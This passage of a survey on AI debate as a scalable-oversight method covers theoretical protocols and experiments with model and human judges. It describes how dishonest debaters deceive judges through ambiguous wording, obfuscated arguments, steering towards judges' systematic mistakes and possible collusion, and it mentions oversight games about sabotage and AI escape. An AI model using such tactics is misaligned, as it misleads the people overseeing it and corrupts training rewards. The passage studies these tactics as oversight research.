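Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The table gives, in per cent, the judge's accuracy on randomly chosen pixels and the share of debates that the honest side won.

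| Pixels | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claimed digit | Debate, liar names one digit at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Making the liar commit to one digit affected the results more than allowing two extra pixels. The test was also hard on the honest side, which lost if any of the nine possible lies worked. Many of the successful lies were that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest side could not show a dark patch where an 8 would be bright.

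The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while searching. The experiment therefore shows what near-perfect play can achieve with an imperfect judge, but not whether training would produce such play. It also compares debate only with randomly chosen pixels. The judge might have done as well with a single honest adviser choosing all the pixels, and much worse with a dishonest one, but nobody measured either case.

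Neither debater could misreport the image's pixels. Irving and colleagues argue that debate in general needs evidence the debaters can't fake, since a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin.

### Questions to an earlier copy

Unlike pixels, words often have several meanings, and a dishonest debater can switch between them. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. She can defend either count because she changes what "between" means so that 5 falls in whichever range Bob disputes.

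When Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of non-expert judges, the dishonest side repeatedly switched between meanings of an ambiguous term. In one problem, about ice floating in a tub, "the iceberg" could mean the ice with or without the air bubble inside it, and the dishonest side used whichever meaning helped at the time. The honest side could rarely explain the switch in the few words allowed.

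Their 2020 remedy was a form of cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice from the point at which she made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the claim he will attack, so it cannot adapt its answer. Bob asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy leaves out 5, he disputes the second count. If it includes 5 in both ranges, he disputes the addition, because it counts 5 twice. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that with a language model this takes only a second query to the same model, with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context.

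In *LM vs LM*, the examiner can miss a falsehood that the respondent repeats consistently. In a debate, such a falsehood still helps Bob because it gives him a fixed statement to attack.

The rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. Alice no longer has to describe each stage of a calculation briefly enough for the judge to read. Bob can hold her to a record far too long for anyone to read, because he can ask a copy of her about any line of it. The result still requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano also worried that, in training, a debater might gain by being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. They suspected that such a game has no stable outcome.

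### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination did not solve a second problem, that of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion, but neither the judge nor the honest debater can feasibly find out which step is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors, but one debater, Alice, claims that it is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that she must be wrong about at least one range. The other debater, Bob, would have to find a factor to say which one, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

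Barnes and Christiano describe a method that works for any false conclusion *F*, so a judge who learned to distrust that particular argument would still face others like it. Alice picks a statement *A* that neither side can settle and that has about an even chance of being true. She claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Because *F* is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and Bob can't tell which. Alice can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false. If Bob has to guess at each round, he will reach the false claim in about one debate in a thousand.

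The judge can't simply reject long arguments in which Bob fails to find an error, since honest arguments can be long too. In both honest and dishonest arguments, nearly every step the judge examines is correct. Barnes and Christiano constructed such dishonest arguments for all the physics problems they were studying and found no feature that set them apart from honest ones. They concluded that when debaters have limited ability, a judge can trust only arguments short enough to check in full or robust enough to survive a few errors. The next two protocols correspond roughly to those two cases.

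### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, works within the first limit. In its simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice cannot hide a flaw in a summary, because she has written out every step and Bob can find the mistake by redoing them.

Debate is called doubly efficient when both the honest debater and the judge need only modest effort. For a task of *T* steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs only slightly more than *T* steps of computation to win, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*.

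A second theorem allows for people who disagree. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75 per cent. If Bob objects, the question goes to a group of human raters, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them agree with her. To stop either side from choosing convenient outcomes, as Alice did with her hundred heads, each debater supplies a random number and the sum decides what happens next, so neither can control the result without knowing the other's number. If Alice gives 0.62 and Bob gives 0.55, the total is 1.17, and the protocol drops the whole number and uses 0.17.

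This theorem requires that the result not be too sensitive to the human answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result may shift by at most *K*δ, where *K* is a constant. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*², regardless of the task's length. But if every step of a task is critical, *K* can be as large as *T*, in which case the protocol does not reduce the number of human judgements.

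A constant number of human answers can still be large. With the figures in the published protocol and *K* = 1, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million human answers. Proofs of this kind seldom aim for the smallest possible numbers, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, so this figure is not an estimate of how many answers a real debate would need today. The theorem only describes how the number of answers grows.

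The more basic restriction is that somebody must be able to write an argument that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. For a legal contract, the argument would have to justify every clause. An expert who is right because of long experience may not be able to write such an argument.

The second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which the judge interacts with only one model. They are designed for the same kind of task, a computation that consults an outside source such as human judgement.

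### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In the 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, Alice can once again summarise, but Bob no longer has to find her mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one of these claims, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and defends or splits the claim in the next round. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the truth.

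Suppose Alice's main claim is false and she splits it into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, though neither side knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and that each of the ten is 90 per cent likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, since he is sure that one of the ten is wrong. If Alice bets that one of his estimates is too low and a person judges that claim, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

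$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$$

She gains nothing on average, and betting the other way does no better. She also forfeits a separate reward at the start of the debate, which she gets only if her answer agrees with Bob's opening estimate, so she no longer benefits from obfuscation.

The same defence can weaken honest arguments. Suppose Alice's main claim is true and depends on ten correct steps. Bob can again say that each step is 90 per cent likely to be correct and that the conclusion is false. Alice can win her bet every time, but she gains only 0.1 from each win. With a hundred necessary steps, Bob would need to put each one only one percentage point below certainty, and Alice would gain almost nothing.

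Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If the probability of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, the probability that the main conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. An argument with ten necessary steps has ρ = 10. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, the claim that most of them did has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. To overturn that majority, Bob would have to lower his estimate for every favourable study by 25 percentage points, and Alice could easily exploit an error that large.

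The theorem has two parts. First, if Alice knows the answers to all the smaller claims and has a stable way of splitting the question, honest play guarantees her a certain average reward against any Bob. Second, for every strategy Alice could use, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power keeps her average reward close to that level multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Wrong answers therefore reduce her average reward, even if nobody can say where they went wrong. The second part doesn't depend on stability, so when stability fails, the protocol may reject a true argument but doesn't start rewarding false ones.

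This result has considerable limits. The bound on Bob's extra work includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of claims in each split. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so in practice *q* has to be very small. The available reward also shrinks as debates get deeper. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, training would need about a thousand debates to get a useful signal, far fewer than the 100,000 needed if Bob had to guess among ten claims in every round. The guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions, so the verdict in any one debate can be wrong.

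The first version of the main theorem defined stability in terms of how likely each claim is given the others, and its proof was invalid. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, defines stability claim by claim, as above.

### How much the judge has to read

The third paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

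They describe a calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or gives the position of a gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the position, then Alice's value for that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates this takes at most

$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits, or 23 for a million gates. The judge can apply the same trick to the job of judging. If deciding who won a debate would itself take a long calculation, Alice writes that calculation out and Bob points to an error in it. The main theorem follows from this. The problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE.

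No protocol can do much better. After reading each bit, the judge chooses between two places to look next, so reading ℓ bits can lead to at most about 2^ℓ different places. If the answer depends on all *n* bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, which takes at least log₂ *n* reads. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most three reads.

A question of a million bits needs at least about 20 reads, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 is enough however complex the problem. By their own formula, a calculation with a million squared gates needs up to 43 reads, and one with a million cubed needs up to 63. These numbers are still tiny compared with the length of the calculation.

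How much these results mean for human judges is less clear. A person reads whole sentences rather than individual bits, and often needs a good deal of context to understand one. The theorem also returns to the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The paper lists debaters with less computing power as an open question.

### Judges with predictable mistakes

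In all these protocols, the judge decides the last step. Suppose a judge correctly classifies every number from 1 to 64 except 51, which the judge believes is prime. The judge is 98 per cent accurate, but Alice's false count of 19 would now win every time, because she can put the extra prime at 51 and leave Bob no other error to challenge. A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to the result of a debate if one side can steer it towards the judge's mistakes.

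The 2023 theorems cover random disagreement among people but not systematic errors by the judge, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is wrong about some set of questions. Voudouris and colleagues took up that problem in 2026. They showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debaters have already learned in training to win this way, which is called judge hacking.

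Suppose a debater could steer the argument to any of 10,000 questions, and a single judge is wrong about 10 per cent of them, or 1,000. Five jurors with the same beliefs would be wrong about the same 1,000. If each juror is wrong about 10 per cent but their mistakes are independent, the majority would be wrong about only 86 on average. A dishonest debater would then have far fewer questions to exploit, but if it knows the jury well, it could still win by steering the argument to one of them.

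Real jurors will fall somewhere between these extremes. The small models that Laddha and colleagues combined into juries shared nearly all their mistakes. Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury, and the best one helped human judges, but none significantly helped model judges. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested other precautions, such as giving more weight to people who judge well, teaching people to judge better, and identifying the subjects on which human verdicts are unreliable. Identifying those subjects may be the most useful precaution, since it does not require the judges to improve.

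### From the game to a trained model

Even a perfect debate game would establish only that honesty is the best strategy, and a trained model might not follow that strategy. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their sketch shows how much else has to be true for such an argument to hold.

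Debate must supply a trustworthy reward, so the human verdicts used in training must favour correct answers reliably enough, and obfuscated arguments must not win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes two further assumptions in the sketch, about exploration and convergence. Exploration matters because training cannot reinforce a kind of honest answer that the model never gives. Convergence means that training settles near the best strategies. Irving and colleagues describe one way this could fail. After both debaters learn to be honest, they gradually lose the ability to spot lies because there are none to spot, and then one of them starts lying and wins for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles.

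The proof for prover-estimator debate doesn't remove this difficulty. It shows that a good enough Bob exists by describing a procedure that would produce one, but nobody could carry out the procedure because it needs the right answers at every step. Training has to find such a Bob in some other way. A low average reward for Alice is a warning sign, because the theorem shows that her average reward stays below a known level if she often answers wrongly against a Bob that plays well.

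The safety case also requires the model to stay honest after training, while it is in use. The setting must tolerate some errors, because a guarantee that holds only on average allows a few wrong answers. Debate might therefore support a safety case for using a model as a research assistant whose work others check, but not for a task where one wrong answer would be disastrous.

The table sets out the main assumptions behind these results.

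| Assumption | What has to be true | What happens if it isn't | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge competence | The judge decides the last small question correctly | Debaters steer towards the judge's mistakes | Jurors who make different mistakes; avoiding subjects that people judge badly |
| Balanced debaters | The honest side can find its opponent's errors, or at least estimate how likely they are | A stronger debater wins with lies that the other can't refute | The same model on both sides; extra computing power for the estimator |
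| Successful training | Training tries honest answers and settles near the best strategies | Debaters go through cycles of lying, or never learn to give some honest answers | Older versions as opponents; watching the prover's average reward |
| Decomposable questions | The question splits into steps that a person can judge, and small errors don't overturn the conclusion | Flaws stay hidden among many steps, or the protocol rejects true but delicate arguments | Writing out the whole argument; relying on many separate pieces of evidence |
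| Access to evidence | Somebody can show the judge the deciding fact, and nobody can fake it | The judge has only the debaters' word for it | Quotations, test results and records that the judge can check |

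## Experiments with language models as judges

The theorems about debate assume a judge who gets the last small question right. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real judge can do that, and researchers often use language models as judges because the models can read thousands of debates cheaply. In the usual design, two copies of a stronger model debate questions with known answers, and researchers measure how often a weaker judge picks the right answer.

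Researchers compare this with two simpler arrangements. In direct answering, the judge gets the question and no help, which shows whether it needed any. In consultancy, the judge hears only one side, so the comparison shows what an opponent adds. If the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge that always believes the consultant scores exactly 50 per cent, which makes this kind of consultancy easy to beat.

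A judge can be weaker than the debaters because it lacks information or because it is less capable. Much of the disagreement between early experiments comes from which of these weaknesses their judges had.

### Hiding the text from the judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo was both judge and debater, so the judge's only disadvantage was not having the story. The debates had three rounds, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.

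With only the question and two possible answers, the judge was right 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. It was right 54 per cent of the time after consultancy, 76 per cent after debate and 92.5 per cent when it could read the story. These figures come from just 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy on a set of 400.

The judge reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The same method made the judge less accurate with consultants, because it helped consultants most when they argued for a wrong answer.

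Much of the judge's accuracy seems to have come from verified quotations. The judge was less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, and more accurate when it saw the quotations without the arguments. The experiment therefore shows that debaters can give a judge evidence it lacks, but it offers weaker support for the claim that a judge can settle a dispute about reasoning.

Khan and colleagues had tried debate with nothing hidden, and it did not work. With GPT-4 as both judge and debaters, debate was less accurate on nine of ten tests than having the model answer alone. GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. Debaters assigned the wrong answer also tended to concede, which makes a judge look better than it is, because it can choose the right answer without weighing the arguments when the dishonest side gives up.

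Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of task, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Four models served as judges, and the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. For three of the datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. For the other six, which included maths, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the article was hidden from the judges, debate also beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. All the judges did best when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, the results on the five text-only collections depended on the judge. In the table, *p* is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

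| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

One result of that strength out of four comparisons is weak evidence. The Gemini 1.5 Pro judge was the same model as the debaters, so there was no gap between them for debate to close. Both papers found a clear benefit only when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Later results for model judges are also mixed, including those in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues that compares model judges with people.

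Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic problems, and the judge itself made the logical mistake in 11 of them, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The other twelve used questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer, much as the debaters did with "the iceberg" in the physics debates.

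### Letting the model choose its side

In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy experiments, the consultant defended the answer that the same model chose when working alone. On the text-only collections with nothing hidden, this answer was right 84 per cent of the time. A judge that always believed the consultant would therefore score 84 per cent without catching any mistakes.

The judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In the matching form of debate, one side defends the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. Judges of these debates caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no higher and sometimes lower. Average accuracy doesn't show how often judges accept wrong answers, which matters for training because a developer who used consultancy verdicts as rewards would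 reinforce the mistakes the model already makes.

### A critic that is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a test with newer models and nothing hidden from the judge. A proposer writes an answer and defends it. A critic, a second copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with the answer, and both can win if the answer is right and the critic agrees. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it would not have chosen, so consultancy is harder for debate to beat than in the earlier experiments.

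The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Hidden tests check whether a program solves a programming problem correctly. In each puzzle, a model has to work out a rule from a few example grids of coloured cells and apply it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The invented examiner near the beginning of this report, which sorted 100 claims, has an F1 of 67 for false claims and 90 for true ones, so its macro-F1 is 78. An examiner that accepted every claim would be right 80 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 44 because its F1 for false claims would be zero. The measure suits this experiment because judges tend to agree with a proposer when no one argues against it.

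The table shows how often each model solved the problems by itself and how many points higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy under the main prompts, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
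| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

In the three pairs that gained, debate helped mainly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. Accepted wrong answers fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent of all cases for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3 to 8.3 per cent for the Gemini pair, and from 27.7 to 18.5 per cent for the Opus pair. About a quarter of the proposer's answers in the larger Qwen pair were wrong, so the judge went from accepting roughly three in five wrong answers to one in three. Rejections of right answers changed by less than two percentage points in all three pairs. In training, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for the mistake.

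Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the pairs that gained, a judge that saw only the answer and the critic's opening position gave the same verdict as after the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, the full debate used about twice as many tokens. Rebuttals might still justify the extra tokens during training, but this experiment did not cover training.

The extra text alone does not explain the gain. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judges of both Qwen pairs a second consultant with its own answer. This made no significant difference to the stronger judge, and the weaker one lost 5.6 points.

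### A fairer prompt and a stronger judge

How much a critic helps depends on how well the judge does without one. Under the main prompt for the programming problems, the judge had to treat the proposer's defence as biased and do its own check of the program. With this prompt, the judge sometimes invented errors. In one case, the proposer and the critic both correctly described a working program, but the judge rejected it for a bug that one line of the program explicitly prevents.

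Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging for the larger Qwen pair with a simpler prompt, and also with the 122-billion-parameter debater as the judge. The table shows the macro-F1 scores, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, main prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122B, main prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
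| 122B, simpler prompt | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The debate scores barely change, while the consultancy scores rise by almost 13 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy scores, and 7.3 points is the safer estimate for this pair. The 1.9 points in the last row could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues did not try simpler prompts on the puzzles, where the gains might also shrink. However, the simpler prompt lowered the scores of the gpt-oss judge, partly because that model then wrote more verdicts that the software could not read.

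### Why two pairs gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

As is usually assumed, checking an answer was easier than producing one for all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing. Debaters that solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems scored between 76 and 91 per cent as checkers. But the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than a judge that saw only the proposed answer, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better, so these critics could add little to their judges' own checking. Greater general ability in the debater is not enough to produce a gain. The debater in the smaller Qwen pair solved 13 points more of the problems than its judge, compared with a gap of less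 than 9 points in the larger Qwen pair.

To find out whether judges checked claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts with correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program on a new input. The table shows the percentage of these transcripts in which the judge had done so.

| Debaters and judge | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
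|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67 | 25 | 53 |

One programming problem asks for a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that are too small to be possible. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge went through the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the program. When the critic argued that the lower limit was wrong, the judge tried a case of its own with three nodes and a total of three. The smallest possible total for three nodes is five, so the judge rejected the program.

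The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table that showed the program handling zero as a special case, although the program contains no such case. It accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

The two conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from only five pairs. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing, so the experiment can't show whether failing just one would prevent a gain. A property unrelated to debate would still have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. The checking rates come from one model's reading of the transcripts, and no person has verified that reading.

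### Overseeing much stronger models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how the capability gap affects oversight across a wider range of models. It treats oversight as a game and gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten times for every loss. In its debates, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters, as expected when debaters compete with each other. On a collection of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

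Engels and colleagues then used the ratings to model a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, as they do in a long task. Adding steps narrows the rating gap at each one but also adds another chance to fail. For a total gap of 400 points, they calculate a success rate of 51.7 per cent for debate. The rates for their other three games are 13.5 per cent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding sabotage hidden in programs, and 9.4 per cent for stopping an AI system from escaping in a role-play. All four rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

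Debate does best in this comparison, but a judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 51.7 per cent is not very reassuring. The calculation also assumes that the debaters oppose each other and don't work together to mislead the judge.

### Shared mistakes and self-preference

A critic that is a copy of the proposer may make the same mistakes. Elasky and colleagues' published counts imply that their critics accepted 22 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 53 per cent (gpt-oss-120B) of the proposer's wrong answers. In most of the cases reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's way of looking at the problem. On the puzzles, for example, it checked the answer against the proposer's rule without checking the rule against the examples.

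The judges in the successful pairs accepted wrong answers about as often as their critics did, which suggests that the judges seldom caught errors the critics missed. Elasky and colleagues did not test a critic from a different model family. That test would be worthwhile because Lu and colleagues found that checkers help most when they come from a different family than the model they check.

One advantage of using copies of the same model on both sides is that if a judge prefers text written by its own model, that preference can't favour either debater. It could matter when different models compete, but there is little evidence from debates. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and suspected that the judges preferred their own model family. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters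 built on the judges' own model, but neither experiment was designed to measure this.

Other biases are better documented. GPT-4-Turbo was biased towards longer arguments, and swapping the order of the two answers sometimes reversed its verdict, even though its confidence stayed above 98 per cent. Khan and colleagues therefore limited the length of arguments and had the judge read every debate in both orders.

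### Testing a judge before relying on it

Elasky and colleagues recommend a small audit before anyone uses debate to label answers. A developer would collect answers from the intended task that are already known to be right or wrong, then have the judge and the critic label them separately. If the critic's macro-F1 is not clearly higher than the judge's, debate is unlikely to help. If it is higher, the judge labels the answers again after reading the critic's opening. The developer can then check whether the judge accepts fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

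A judge can score well with the critic's help without checking anything. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. Copying is harmless while the critic is honest, but then the developer could use the critic's verdicts without a judge. The judge is useful because it might catch a critic that is wrong or dishonest. To test whether it can, the audit should include false objections to right answers and false endorsements of wrong ones, written to look like the critic's ordinary work, which a judge that only copies will accept.

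The audit also needs enough answers to detect a small gain. With 120 puzzles, the interval around the Gemini pair's 14-point gain ran from 6 to 23 points, so a sample of that size could easily miss a 5-point gain. It also makes sense to try more than one prompt, because the prompt substantially changed the larger Qwen pair's results.

### What known answers cannot show

Tasks with official answer keys can still give misleading results. Elasky and colleagues found faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used programming test. One task's instructions implied a list of ten dates, but its test required nine. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, debate appeared to raise the share of wrong answers a judge accepted from 30 to 90 per cent. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty instructions and tests.

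A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most debate experiments record whether the judge rejected a flawed solution but not whether it found the flaw. A judge that rejects solutions for bad reasons may fail on a new kind of problem. In a maths trial by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer reached the right number, and the critic approved the most important step without checking it. That trial would be counted as a success if only final answers were scored. Recchia and colleagues have collected solutions with flaws marked by experts, in subjects from medicine to programming, so researchers can test whether a critic finds the same flaw as the expert.

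A research plan or an essay may have no answer key, and nobody can run the audit in the same way without one. Experts could label a sample, but they may disagree or share a blind spot. False objections could also be harder to dismiss. Critics wrongly objected to a correct answer in at most 1.7 per cent of the puzzle cases, but in 3.0 to 10.7 per cent of the programming cases. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible because the judge can't run the program, whereas it can check a false rule against the example grids. An objection to a research plan may be even harder to check.

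Debate may also favour answers that are easy to defend. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model predicting the next word of a document. Its prediction may be right because of many small patterns that it can't explain, while a different word is easier to argue for. Training by debate could then teach the model to choose the more defensible word, even when those patterns are better evidence.

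## Experiments with human judges

Debate was meant to help people supervise AI systems, so the most direct test is to have people judge the debates. Human judging is slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues (2026) collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models but only 507 from people.

### Short arguments about a story

The first results were discouraging. In April 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, which used multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Professional writers read each story, argued in up to 500 characters for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and chose short supporting quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to pick one of the two answers. They could always open the story, and in some rounds they also saw either the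 quotations or both the quotations and the arguments. They were most accurate with the quotations but no arguments, and least accurate with only the story.

The writers had not responded to each other, so nobody had pointed out the faults in the wrong arguments. In October 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed them five minutes per decision. Judges chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2 per cent of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be chance. The arguments also made no clear difference under a new scoring rule that rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75 per cent sure.

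### A story the judge cannot read

Those judges could look for the answer themselves. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

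$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. This rewards honest probabilities and discourages long sessions.

Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debate and 74 per cent after consultancy (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancy. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. A judge who stopped immediately and gave 50–50 odds would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average.

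Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant. The typical faults in debates look easier to fix. In 46 per cent of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in a third the judge stopped too early.

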